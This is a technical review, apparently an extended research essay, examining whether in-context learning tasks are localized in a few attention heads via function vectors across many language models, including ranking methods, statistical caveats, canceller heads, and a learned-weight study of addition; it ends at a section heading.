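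The default settings differ slightly from those of 2023. Da Silva and colleagues took the better of 2 and 16 heads for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the better of 2 and 64 for larger models, always at strength 1. Todd and colleagues had used more heads for Llama 2 13B and 70B, so the default row may understate what their recipe would achieve on those models. However, the default row also favours the recipe by using the best layer for each combination, whereas the 2023 recipe fixed one layer for each model.

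The rise from 20 to 52 per cent is the largest effect in the table. The search varied the head count and the strength together, so the rise doesn't show that many models need more heads than the default allows. In the invented example above, the default settings would have given a recovery of 0.20 from two heads, and the search would have raised it to 0.80 without adding any heads. The evidence about head counts therefore has to come from the results for individual models and tasks.

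In 27 of the 36 models, 512 heads is at least half of the total, and the top of the search range, 1,024, includes every head. If a vector fails in one of these models at every number of heads tried, including too few heads is probably not the reason. Something else must be wrong, such as the ranking, the use of average outputs, or the assumption that adding one vector at one layer can replace a set of examples.

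Task vectors support this point. Because a task vector is the whole state at its layer, it cannot leave out an important head from that layer or any before it. Even so, task vectors reached 90 per cent recovery in only 35 per cent of combinations. They worked reasonably on all nine of GPT-J's tasks, which agrees with the original results, but Qwen 2 7B failed to recover its performance on many of the same tasks. Size seemed to help: all seven of the models with at least 13 billion parameters that the researchers tested this way did decently. (Software changes prevented them from running task vectors on the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models, so this row covers fewer models than the full 36.)

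In the table, the searched function vectors do better than the task vectors, 52 per cent to 35 per cent at the 90 per cent level, but they had many more settings to search. For a task vector, the only setting is the layer. For a function vector, the researchers also tried up to 64 combinations of head count and strength at each layer and kept the best. With only two head counts and one strength to choose from, function vectors did worse than task vectors at every level in the table.

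Both methods depended heavily on the choice of layer. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked in a narrow band of layers and did little elsewhere, so their peak was high but their average was low. Fixing the layer a third of the way up, as Todd and colleagues did, would have missed the best layer in many of these models.

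#### Fifty words and thousands of settings

With 50 word pairs, each word is worth two percentage points, and the standard error of a measured accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

At an accuracy of 60 per cent, this is about 7 points. In the invented example, two heads got 32 words out of 50 right (0.64), and 64 heads got 30. That difference would give an experimenter no good reason to prefer either head count.

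Taking the maximum adds to the problem. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and the errors in their measured scores are independent. The best of the ten would then score about 71 per cent on average, through luck alone. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all the settings for a task are tested on the same words and their errors will tend to be correlated. But the search has far more than ten settings, and the reported score is the maximum itself. A more cautious design would choose the setting on one group of words and measure its accuracy on another.

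Da Silva and colleagues call their summary optimistic. They say they used 50 pairs to save computing time and because only large changes in accuracy bear on their hypotheses. For each combination of a smaller model and a task, building the vector took about 40 minutes and searching the settings took another hour and a half. For a larger model, building the vector took four hours and searching the settings took two and a half. The whole search took roughly 1,050 GPU hours.

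Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes vectors look more effective than they are. The finding that a quarter of combinations stay below half of five-example accuracy is therefore fairly reliable, but the 52 per cent that reach 90 per cent recovery is more likely to be too high than too low. Part of the improvement over the default settings must also be due to chance, because more settings were tried, though chance alone seems unlikely to explain why so many combinations moved from below half to above it.

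When scores are close, the best-scoring head count is a poor guide to how many heads a model needs. Da Silva and colleagues charted the best head count for each model and task, including only cases with at least 10 per cent accuracy, because a best head count is meaningless for a vector that never works. But if a model gets 40 words right with 16 heads and 41 with 256, the chart will show 256. The smallest head count that comes within a few words of the maximum would be more useful, and the study gives this kind of information for two contrasting cases.

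### Capital cities in GPT-J and Mistral

On the capital-cities task, a vector made from two of GPT-J's 448 heads, less than half a per cent, came close to the best score that the search found for that model. This result largely held when the other settings changed. It is as clear an example as the study contains of a few heads being enough for a task.

Two heads is fewer than the ten that Todd and colleagues chose for the same model, but the results are compatible. The plateau they found summarized results across many tasks, and they did not scale the vector. The new result covers a single task on which GPT-J had already done well in 2023, and the search could scale up a two-head vector until it was long enough to have an effect.

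With capital cities as the task, the function vector for Mistral 7B v0.3 had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads (12.5 per cent), and its accuracy kept improving up to 512 heads, half the total. Da Silva and colleagues describe this as some evidence against localization for this model and task. Mistral needed 64 times as many heads as GPT-J for a useful effect, or about 28 times as large a share of its total.

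The search roughly doubles the number of heads at each step, so it can only place the threshold somewhere between 65 and 128 heads. A sudden improvement in that range could mean that dozens of heads each add a little until the vector is strong enough to change the answer, or that one or two important heads rank between 65th and 128th and the rest add almost nothing. Adding one head at a time would show whether accuracy climbs steadily or jumps.

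The published charts also make GPT-J and Mistral hard to compare directly. The GPT-J chart covers every strength tested from 0.5 to 64 and head counts from 2 upwards, whereas the Mistral chart covers only strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 and head counts from 64 to 512. The remaining Mistral results are in the study's online repository. The paper reports that Mistral's smallest vectors stayed ineffective even at high strengths, where a vector of two heads would have had its best chance of working, but its charts don't show those results.

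The researchers picked these models to illustrate a contrast, so neither is necessarily typical. Across the full set, they found almost no pattern to which models responded well to function vectors. OLMo 2 did fairly well, much like the earlier OLMo. Results for Gemma 2 varied, and its largest version, with 27 billion parameters, did especially badly. The comparison shows that a head count that suits one model can be useless in another of similar size, even on a task as simple as naming a capital.

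### Which tasks needed more heads

Da Silva and colleagues also grouped the tasks and averaged peak recovery over the models at each head count. Opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation into English did best with relatively few heads, which the researchers count as some evidence for localization on these tasks. Translation out of English recovered more performance with 64 or 128 heads than with 2, 16 or 32. It was also the only group of tasks on which many models responded poorly whatever the settings.

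The two directions of translation use the same kind of word pairs and differ only in the language of the answer. A vector for "wolf → loup" has to make the model find the French word for an English one, while a vector for "loup → wolf" only has to make it answer in English. Most of these models were trained on far more English than French, so they may tend to answer in English without much help. If so, a vector for translating out of English would have to carry more information or change the model's usual behaviour more. The study doesn't test this explanation.

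Scoring may also account for some of the gap. Accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it misses cases like the one Todd and colleagues saw on GPT-J, where a vector made "loup" much more likely but not the most likely token. A vector built from 32 heads might therefore contain much of the right information and still score badly, and adding another 32 could make the correct token the top prediction. Measuring the probability of the correct answer at each head count would help show whether the improvement is gradual or sudden.

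Averaging over models can also hide how individual models behave. Suppose half the models reach a recovery of 0.9 with only two heads, and the other half stay at zero until they have 128, then also reach 0.9. The average is 0.45 at low head counts and 0.9 from 128 upwards, which suggests that a few heads work moderately well and more work better, although no model in the example follows that pattern. The real averages combine models with 208 heads and models with 5,120, as well as base and post-trained models, which Da Silva and colleagues found to differ more at high head counts. They stress that the averages hide a lot of variation. The improvement at 64 to 128 heads is therefore best read as a tendency across the set and shouldn't be used as a setting for any particular model.

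#### When more heads make the vector worse

For the tasks that work best with few heads, adding more eventually lowers recovery, even though the larger vector still includes the outputs of the heads that worked on their own. The recipe adds each head's whole average output, and a low-ranked head's output may mostly encode the layout of the prompt, the position in the text or something else that the examples have in common. Hundreds of such outputs can outweigh the useful part of the vector.

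Some heads may work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If many of the lower-ranked heads are cancellers, a vector built from more heads would include more of them, and its accuracy could fall even though it contains more information about the task.

The range of strengths could be partly responsible too. The search could lengthen a vector up to 64 times but shorten it only by half. A sum over 512 heads may be much longer than a sum over two, and at half strength it might still be long enough to disrupt the state it is added to. If that happened often, some large vectors would have scored better at a strength of 0.1 or 0.05, which the search did not include, and the results would make a small number of heads look better than it is. Lower strengths would not help the smallest vectors in Mistral, which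 had no effect, but the possibility that they would help larger ones weakens the evidence that a task such as past tenses is best served by a few heads.

### Newer models and longer answers

All 36 models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-J, the model with the clearest evidence for a small set of heads, is among the oldest. Da Silva and colleagues note that many newer models were already available when they wrote and might give different results. Wang and colleagues still used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in 2026. For Gemma 2, they chose much larger shares of heads than the original recipe did, but far smaller than the half of all heads that gave the best results for capital cities in Mistral.

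The tasks are similarly limited. Each has a short answer that can be scored from one token, and a model can usually infer the rule from a few pairs. In-context learning also covers prompts whose examples show how to classify a long passage, follow an unusual format or carry out several steps in order. A vector for such a task might have to influence many output tokens, while these experiments measured only the first. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks could be easier or harder to steer than the ones they chose.

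## Does needing many heads show that the information is spread out?

Da Silva and colleagues count the 128 heads that Mistral 7B v0.3 needed for capital cities as some evidence against localization. They reason similarly about post-trained models, which do better than base models when the vector has many heads, and suggest that post-training may produce "more distributed access to information". The step from "the vector needs many heads" to "the information is spread over many heads" looks short, but it depends on several premises:

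1. A vector made from the few top-ranked heads does not make the model do the task.
2. A vector made from many top-ranked heads does.
3. If a few heads carried the task information, they would be at the top of the ranking.
4. If the vector included those heads, adding it at one layer would make the model do the task.
5. So no small set of heads carries the task information.

The first two premises are measurements, but the third and fourth are assumptions about how the experimenter ranks the heads and delivers their outputs. If either assumption is false, a few heads could carry the task even though the vector needs hundreds of them.

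"Spread out" can also mean either that many heads each carry a copy of the same information or that each carries a different piece of it. If they carry copies, any one of them could be sufficient, and only the exclusivity claim fails. The conclusion in step 5 holds only if each head carries a different piece. A head count alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and it can mislead in either direction. For example, two heads are enough for capital cities in GPT-J, but a hundred others might hold the same information.

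### More heads make a longer vector

Adding heads changes the length of the vector as well as its content. If every head's average output has length $c$, then $n$ outputs pointing the same way sum to a vector of length $nc$, and $n$ outputs at right angles to each other sum to one of length $\sqrt{n}\,c$. Going from 2 heads to 128 therefore makes the vector between 8 and 64 times as long. The longer vector might work only because it is long enough to change the model's answer.

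Suppose the model answers "Paris" to "France →" once the total push towards that answer reaches 1, and each of four heads pushes 0.4. If all four heads write the same thing, their pushes add up and grow with the strength $\lambda$. If each head instead writes a different part of the task, such as "answer with a city" or "choose the seat of government", each part adds at most 0.4 in the later layers, however strongly the vector expresses it.

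| Total push towards "Paris" (invented) | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Different parts, λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Same direction, λ = 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Different parts, λ = 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At a strength of 1, the two versions give identical results, and an experimenter would conclude in both cases that the task needs three heads. At a strength of 2.5, one head is enough if the heads write the same thing, but if they carry different parts, one head is not enough at any value of $\lambda$.

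In principle, the joint search over head count and strength answers this objection well, because it includes strengths up to 64. If head outputs have similar lengths, two heads at that strength make a vector as long as 128 perfectly aligned heads at a strength of 1. Real outputs are unlikely to align perfectly, so a lower strength would usually be enough. The main exception would be a model whose lower-ranked heads produce much longer outputs than its top ones, which is possible because heads are ranked by their effect and not by the length of their output.

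The published plot for Mistral varies the strength $\lambda$ only between 0.5 and 2, and only for vectors of 64 heads or more. If the heads' outputs are similar in length, 64 heads at a strength of 2 make a vector at least as long as 128 heads at a strength of 1. So if the 128-head vector works at a strength of 1, length doesn't explain why the 64-head vector fails. Da Silva and colleagues report that vectors with fewer heads failed across the whole search, so strength alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

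#### What scaling cannot fix

Strength has a close relative that the search over $\lambda$ cannot rule out. Write the average output of head $j$ as $s + e_j$, where $s$ is a task component that every head has in common and $e_j$ is everything else, such as the layout of the prompts. A vector from $n$ heads is then

$$v = n\,s + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

If the $e_j$ all have length $\sigma$ and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio of task to everything else is

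$$\frac{n\,|s|}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{|s|}{\sigma}$$

Multiplying $v$ by $\lambda$ leaves this ratio unchanged, while adding heads increases it. If the unrelated part of each output is five times as long as the task part, the ratio is about 0.3 with 2 heads, 0.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 128. If the model responds only when the ratio is above 2, $v$ needs more than 100 heads whatever the value of $\lambda$, even though each head carries the whole task component.

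An experimenter could test this by removing the unrelated part of each head's output before summing, for example by subtracting the head's average output on ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* builds its vectors in roughly this way, injecting only the difference between a head's output on task prompts and its expected output on a general corpus. If a handful of heads were then enough for Mistral, the other heads in the original vector served mainly to outweigh the unrelated part.

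### Heads that work only in combination

For each head count $n$, the sweep tests only the top $n$ heads in the ranking. Mistral has 523,776 possible pairs of heads, and the two-head vector tests one of them. Its failure is evidence against localization only if the ranking would have put a successful pair in the top two places.

Ranking heads by patching them one at a time can miss a pair that works as an AND gate. Suppose later layers produce "Paris" only if head A has written "city" and head B has written "seat of government". Both heads then score zero, and their ranks among the many heads that score near zero depend mostly on noise.

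The sweep would then find the pair only by chance. If A and B are ranked at random among Mistral's 1,024 heads, the chance that both are in the top $n$ is $n(n-1)/(1024 \times 1023)$. This is about 1.6 per cent for the top 128, 6 per cent for the top 256 and 25 per cent for the top 512. The vector would most likely fail until it included more than half of the model's heads, so the information would look widely spread even though two heads were enough.

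Random variation can cause useful heads to rank too low, even when they work alone. Suppose a head's indirect effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, an invented figure similar in size to the largest average effects in GPT-J. Its average over 25 shuffled prompts for one task then has a standard error of 0.01. A head that truly raises the probability of the right answer by half a percentage point on that task would be hard to tell from a head that does nothing. Averaging over all the tasks reduces the noise, but it also lowers the score of a head that matters for only one. Da Silva and colleagues chart each head's effect by task and see the same few heads recur across tasks in GPT-J but varied patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, so a list shared across tasks should suit GPT-J better.

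The ranking may also undervalue heads that carry the kind of answer needed, such as a city, because shuffled prompts already show this and a bare "France →" does not. If this is why Mistral needs so many heads, a vector built from far fewer should work on shuffled prompts. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on both kinds of prompt, but the 36-model sweep used only prompts without examples, so its results can't be used to test this prediction.

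A more direct test would start from a vector that works, such as Mistral's 128-head vector, and remove its heads one at a time, putting a head back only if accuracy falls without it. The other heads have to stay out as the test continues, or two heads with the same information would both look unnecessary. With 50 test words, one pass through the heads at a fixed layer and strength takes 6,400 runs of the model, far fewer than ranking the heads took in GPT-J. If five heads turn out to be enough, the ranking was the reason so many seemed necessary. If nearly all 128 have to stay, the case for spread-out information is much stronger, at least for vectors of this kind.

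### Heads that push against the answer

The sum could also fail at small head counts because it includes heads that oppose each other. Suppose the highest-ranked head pushes the answer 0.6 towards "Paris" and the second pushes it 0.6 away, while every later head pushes 0.2 towards it. The two-head vector has a total push of zero, and scaling it changes nothing. With seven heads, the total reaches the threshold of 1, so the task seems to need seven. But the first head alone would have been enough at a strength of 2. (Da Silva and colleagues started their sweep at two heads, so it includes no single-head vectors.)

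*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (June 2026) provides some evidence that opposing heads exist. The study covers three small Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on two synthetic tasks, giving six settings. Each prompt shows four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B, followed by a new pair. The hidden rule might be that the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7, so "3,5" is A and "1,2" is B. One task uses comparisons like this, and the other uses rules based on whether the sum is divisible by some number.

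The study selects heads in two stages. It first measures how far each head's output points towards the correct label and away from the other, and shortlists heads where this measure is especially large or depends on the labels in the examples. It then changes the rule in the examples while keeping the final query the same, and intervenes on each head's direct contribution to the answer. A head is a "writer" if it moves the answer towards the one the original rule requires by at least 5 per cent of the total change, and a "canceller" if it moves the answer at least that far the other way. Across the six settings, this gives 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualifies on both tasks.

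The study tests the groups by setting their outputs to zero on 500 new prompts and measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison rules, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Comparison rules, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Comparison rules, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
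| Divisibility rules, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Divisibility rules, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Divisibility rules, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

A shift of +0.29 multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 1.3. In the first setting, removing either group alone has a clear effect, but removing both has almost none. An experimenter who measured only the combined effect would have concluded that these 14 heads don't matter.

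That near-perfect balance is the exception among the six settings, and it depends on the method of removal. In the same model, removing both groups by replacing their outputs with their task averages instead of zero lowered the readout by 0.17. But in every setting, with either method, removing the cancellers raised the readout and removing the writers lowered it.

#### Could cancellers explain the Mistral result?

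Opposing heads can explain a high head count only if some of them rank near the top, and it isn't clear that any do. The recipe ranks heads by signed effect, so a head that makes the right answer less likely gets a negative score and enters the vector last. Consistently opposing heads would therefore better explain why very large vectors get worse than why small ones fail.

However, the ranking averages over tasks, and a head can help with one task and hinder another. In the study, removing the group of cancellers found on comparison rules in the 410M model lowered the score for the correct answer on opposites by 1.56, so the group was helping on that task. Removing the same group raised the score on capital cities. If the ranking covered both tasks, heads like these could rank high because they help with opposites, and then weaken the vector for capitals.

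It is unknown whether this happens in Mistral. The study did not select its heads by indirect effect, and according to the study, measuring how far the two selections overlap would require a matched comparison. It also removed heads from full prompts, whereas a function vector adds heads' average outputs to a prompt without examples. A head that suppresses an answer in a full prompt may not do so when its average output is added to a prompt without examples.

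The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Before any removal, the models got only 55 to 61 per cent of the labels right, on tasks with two possible answers. Removing the cancellers raised this by 2.4 to 6.8 points. However, the labels may not be equally common. If the digits and rules are drawn evenly, and A always means that the rule holds, a model that always answers B would score about 61 per cent on comparison rules and 71 per cent on divisibility rules. The largest gain, from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, could therefore come partly from a shift towards the more common label. Such a shift might also explain why, on divisibility rules, replacing both groups with their averages raised accuracy in all three models, to between 64 and 67 per cent, even though the average readout moved towards the wrong label. The selection stage is partly protected against such shifts, because the query stays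 the same while the rule changes.

Researchers can detect opposition in a function vector by measuring each head's indirect effect on the task and leaving out heads with negative scores. If a small vector for capitals then starts to work in Mistral, opposition was the reason for the high head count. The measurement has to include the sign, because a ranking by size alone can pick out either cancellers or writers. When the study ranked heads that way on comparison rules, the top 20 in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. On divisibility rules, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

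### Delivering every output at one layer

Premise 4 holds only if a set of head outputs still works when the experimenter adds all of them at a single layer. In a normal run, layers 6 onwards can use the output of a head in layer 5, while a head in layer 20 adds its output only after the first 19 layers have finished. If the experimenter adds both outputs at the start of layer 12, layers 6 to 11 can no longer use the first, and layers 12 to 19 process the second, which they would not normally receive.

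This could make a vector need more heads than the task does. Suppose the layer-5 head carries the whole task, and layers 6 to 11 convert its output into a form that the rest of the model can use. Dozens of later heads might then pass on the converted version. Adding the layer-5 output at layer 12 does nothing, because the conversion never happens. Adding the later heads works, because their outputs are already in the right form. The vector would need many heads even though all of them are relaying what one head supplied. (Adding the vector at layer 5 would avoid the problem in this example, but if a second essential head wrote its output much later, no single layer might suit both.)

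The test is to add each head's average output at its own layer. When Todd and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, it made little difference on most tasks, but their vector combined only ten heads, mostly from neighbouring layers. Mistral's 128 heads may come from many more of its 32 layers, so the GPT-J result is a poor guide to what would happen in Mistral. If 2 or 16 heads became enough when added at their own layers, premise 4 would be false for Mistral.

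Both versions add the heads' average outputs to the same heads' outputs on the bare prompt. With two heads, keeping the original outputs makes little difference to the state. With 512, half of Mistral's heads contribute twice, once with their output on "France →" and once with their average from the full prompts. Replacing their outputs, as in the patching step, would avoid this.

### What a very large vector contains

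The larger the vector, the less its success reveals about particular heads. When $n$ equals the number of heads in the model, the vector is the average of everything that attention adds to the last position. Using the residual stream equation, and writing a bar for an average over the task prompts, this is

$$v_{\text{all}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \bar a_{\ell j} = \bar h_L - \bar h_0 - \sum_{\ell} \bar m_\ell$$

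Here $\bar h_L$ is the average state after the last layer, $\bar h_0$ is the encoding of the last token, and $\bar m_\ell$ is the average output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The equation doesn't depend on how the heads are ranked, because their sum is the same in any order. In Mistral, this happens at 1,024 heads, the largest number in the sweep.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so a vector that includes all of them includes the ones that carry the task, whether there are two or a thousand. Its success would not be evidence that the information is widely spread. The vector could still fail, because it also includes every unrelated or opposing output, but premise 2 adds little support to the argument. Nearly all the evidence for spread-out information comes from the failure of the small vectors, and the ranking and the method of delivery can distort that result.

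The problem is less extreme at 512 heads, but still serious. A random half of Mistral's heads would include any given head with a probability of 50%. If three heads each carried the whole task, the random half would include at least one of them about seven times in eight. So even a ranking no better than chance could produce a vector that includes the output of a head sufficient for the task, though the other 511 outputs might hide its effect.

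### Controls for a fair test

A sweep over head counts would be much easier to interpret with three controls:

- **Random heads.** For every head count, build vectors from randomly chosen heads and search the same layers and strengths. If 128 random heads do as well in Mistral as the top 128, the ranking isn't finding anything special, and the result only shows that large sums work.
- **Matched length.** Scale every vector to the same length before comparing head counts, and repeat the comparison at several lengths. To give every vector a length of $r$, the experimenter sets $\lambda = r/\lVert v_n\rVert$, where $\lVert v_n\rVert$ is the length of the unscaled vector from $n$ heads. A difference that remains must come from the vectors' directions. The random vectors need the same treatment, or they may fail only because they are shorter.
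- **Held-out ranking.** Rank the heads on one group of words, choose the head count, layer and strength on a second, and measure accuracy on a third. Repeating this with different groups would show how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts.

Neither Todd and colleagues nor Da Silva and colleagues report a comparison with random heads. The search over $\lambda$ partly matches the vectors' lengths, but it doubles $\lambda$ at each step and the summary includes only the best score, so it doesn't show whether small and large vectors performed differently at the same length. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of heads for each model, so their search over strengths doesn't show how many heads the vector needs.

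*Attention Mean Fields* offers a partial example of held-out ranking. It selects ten heads by how far their output departs from its expected value, and repeats the selection on three separate splits of the data. Between seven and ten of the heads stay the same. This suggests that the top of that ranking is fairly stable, but the study ran the 2023 ranking, which the sweep used, only once per task, so it didn't test that ranking's stability. The comparison also doesn't cover heads ranked between 65th and 128th, where Mistral's vector starts to work.

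Testing random heads would not take much compute. The experimenter has already recorded every head's average output to rank the heads, so building a new vector requires no further patching. One search takes an hour and a half for one of the smaller models, so twenty random draws at every head count would take about 30 hours per task. Fixing the layer would reduce this to about one hour in a 32-layer model.

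A variant of the random control could provide direct evidence that the information is spread out. The experimenter would exclude Mistral's top 128 heads and build vectors from groups of the remaining 896. If several groups with no heads in common each made the model name capitals, the information would have to be copied in many places. If a large group worked but no small group did, even after a search that allowed for combinations of heads, opposition between them and the right layers, that would favour the view that the information is split into pieces across many heads.

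## Can a better method find a smaller set, or do without choosing heads?

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built function vectors for simple addition from 33 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. With the 33 heads that had the highest indirect effects, the model got 31 per cent of answers right on prompts without examples. With 33 heads found by a new search, it got 85 per cent, close to the 87 per cent it reaches with five examples. Both vectors were plain sums of the same number of heads, so the choice of heads made the difference. The first ranking alone would suggest that the task needs far more heads than it does.

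### Learning a weight for every head

The task is to add a fixed number $k$. If $k$ is 17, a prompt might contain "5 → 22" and "40 → 57" and end with "25 →", for which the right answer is 42. Hu and colleagues used values of $k$ from 1 to 30, inputs from 1 to 100, and the post-trained version of the model.

Instead of scoring heads separately, they gave each head a weight $c_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1 and built the vector

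$$v_k(c) = \sum_{\ell, j} c_{\ell j}\, \bar a^{\,k}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a^{\,k}_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output over 100 prompts that demonstrate adding $k$. They injected this vector by the standard recipe and adjusted all 1,024 weights together to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[-\log p(x+k \mid x, v_k(c))\big] + 0.05 \sum_{\ell, j} c_{\ell j}$$

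The first term falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The second adds 0.05 for each head at full weight, so a head keeps its weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset this penalty. Because the weights change together, the search, unlike a ranking that tests heads one at a time, can in principle keep two heads that work only in combination or drop a head whose information another already supplies.

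The researchers fitted the weights on 25 values of $k$ and held out the other five. After the search, 33 heads had a weight above 0.2 and the other 991 had a weight below 0.01. On the five held-out values, the weighted vector reached 87 per cent, compared with 92 per cent with examples, so the weights were not specific to the values used to fit them. Only 13 of the 33 heads were also among the top 33 by indirect effect.

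The advantage of the search over the older ranking is that it optimizes exactly what the test measures, which is accuracy on bare prompts when every output enters at a single layer. A head that matters in normal operation but whose output is useless at that layer would get a weight of zero. The 33 heads are therefore a good set for this kind of vector, but not necessarily the ones the model relies on. The limit on the weights may also have made the set larger than necessary. Of the 33 heads, 21 ended at the limit of exactly 1, which suggests that without it the search would have given some of them more weight and perhaps used fewer heads.

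### From 33 heads to three

Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the 33 heads only told the model to answer with a number. To test this, they replaced a head's average for one value of $k$ with its average over all 30 values, which keeps whatever the tasks have in common and removes $k$. If $T$ is the set of heads that still carry $k$ and $S$ is the full set of 33, the vector becomes

$$v_k = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in T} \bar a^{\,k}_{\ell j} + \sum_{(\ell,j) \in S \setminus T} \bar a^{\,\text{all}}_{\ell j}$$

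| Heads that still carry $k$ | Their strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 1 | 85% |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 1 | 83% |
| Best three | 1 | 79% |
| Best two | 1 | 61% |
| Best one | 1 | 21% |
| Best one | 6 | 85% |
| Second-best one | 5 | 83% |
| Third-best one | 5 | 66% |
| Any other head in layers 13 and 15 | best found | 19% or less |

Three heads keep 91 per cent of the accuracy the model has when given examples, hence the claim that three of 1,024 heads carry most of the task. But the vector still includes the other 30 heads. Their total is the same for every $k$, so one fixed vector could replace them, though Hu and colleagues don't report what the three heads achieve without it. Three heads are enough to specify which number to add if something else specifies the kind of task.

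The number three also depends on the strength. One head multiplied by six does as well as all 33, and a different head multiplied by five does almost as well. At a strength of 1, the information seems to be split among three heads, but higher strengths show that at least two of them each hold nearly all of it. Either of those two heads alone is therefore enough to convey $k$ for this task.

When the researchers removed $k$ from the three heads' outputs during normal five-example prompts, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent, while removing three random heads from the 33 rarely had an effect. So the three heads also matter in normal operation, though about half of the accuracy remains without them.

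The count also leaves out the heads that prepare the information. The three heads read mainly from the example answers. From the "22" in "5 → 22", the best head reads a signal that matches 17, the difference, better than any other number, even in prompts where each example has a different $k$. Other heads must already have brought information about the 5 to the position of "22" for this signal to be there. A function vector contains only what heads write at the last token, so no method of choosing its heads will count these earlier ones.

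The examples also affect one another. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each of the five answers signalled the correct $k$ and correlated these measurements across prompts. For the best head, the ten pairwise correlations sum to about −1.7 on average. If the examples' errors were independent, the sum would be near zero, and the lowest possible sum for five signals is −2.5. So when one example's signal is too weak, the others tend to make up for it. They call this self-correction, and it means that the positions the heads read from already reflect more than one example.

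### Six numbers for one value of k

Each head computes an output of 128 numbers before projecting it into the residual stream. Hu and colleagues took a head's 30 average outputs, one for each $k$, and looked for the directions in which they differ most. Six directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. When they kept only these directions in the three heads' outputs, accuracy fell from 79 to 76 per cent.

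Within those six dimensions, they found directions along which the output rises and falls as a regular wave as $k$ increases. The waves have periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Two waves with the same period work like the two coordinates of a point on a circle. The table shows what such a code looks like for 17 and two other numbers. (Each fitted wave has its own starting point, but here they all start at zero.)

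| $k$ | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10, cosine | Period 10, sine | Period 25 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 18 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | −0.64 |

The first four waves have the same values for 7 and 17, because they depend only on the last digit. The two slow waves differ between 7 and 17 but change little between 17 and 18. The code therefore divides into four dimensions for the last digit and two for the rough size.

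To check that the model uses the code this way, the researchers kept only the last-digit part of the best head's output. The model then usually got the last digit of its answer right but often got the whole number wrong. For 25 + 17, it might answer 32 or 52. When they removed the last-digit part and kept the rest, the last digit was usually wrong, and last-digit errors accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Removing only the wave with period 2, which separates odd from even, had little effect. The two waves with period 10 already determine the last digit, so the model may not need the period-2 wave.

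A circular code suits addition because adding numbers becomes adding angles. On a circle with ten steps of 36 degrees, 25 is at 180 degrees and 17 is at 252. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, or two steps, and this matches the last digit of 25 + 17 = 42. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar codes when models do ordinary addition with no examples to learn from.

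### Why addition may be unusually concentrated

This suggests one reason to be careful about extending the result to opposites or capitals. Llama 3 probably already has machinery for adding two numbers, so the heads may only need to supply the second number, and specifying one of thirty values of $k$ takes less than five bits. Everything else about the 30 tasks is the same, including the layout, the range of inputs and the kind of answer, and the method that finds three heads is designed to ignore these shared features. A vector that distinguishes "give the opposite" from "translate into French" has to identify the operation itself.

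Even for addition, the result doesn't extend to every model.

| Accuracy at adding $k$ | With examples | Heads chosen by learned weight | Heads chosen by indirect effect | Three heads carry $k$ | Best single head, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 87% | 85% | 31% | 79% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 50% | 62% | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 75% | 10% | 70% | 95% |
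| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 34% | 12% | 29% | 29% |

In the two smaller Llama models, a single scaled head gave much higher accuracy than the full prompt. The head's average over 100 prompts is probably a cleaner signal of $k$ than the model can get from a few examples. In Qwen 2.5, the vector did best with 210 heads, but it recovered little more than a third of the accuracy the model reached with examples. Using the learned weights instead of a plain sum raised this to 61 per cent.

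Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats every number below 100 as one token. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why two of Qwen's three heads have no wave-like code. Splitting numbers may also make the task harder to steer, since one vector at the arrow has to influence an answer several tokens long. A small set of heads may still carry the task in Qwen, but a search that considered all the heads together did not find one.

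### Choosing heads by how unusual their output is

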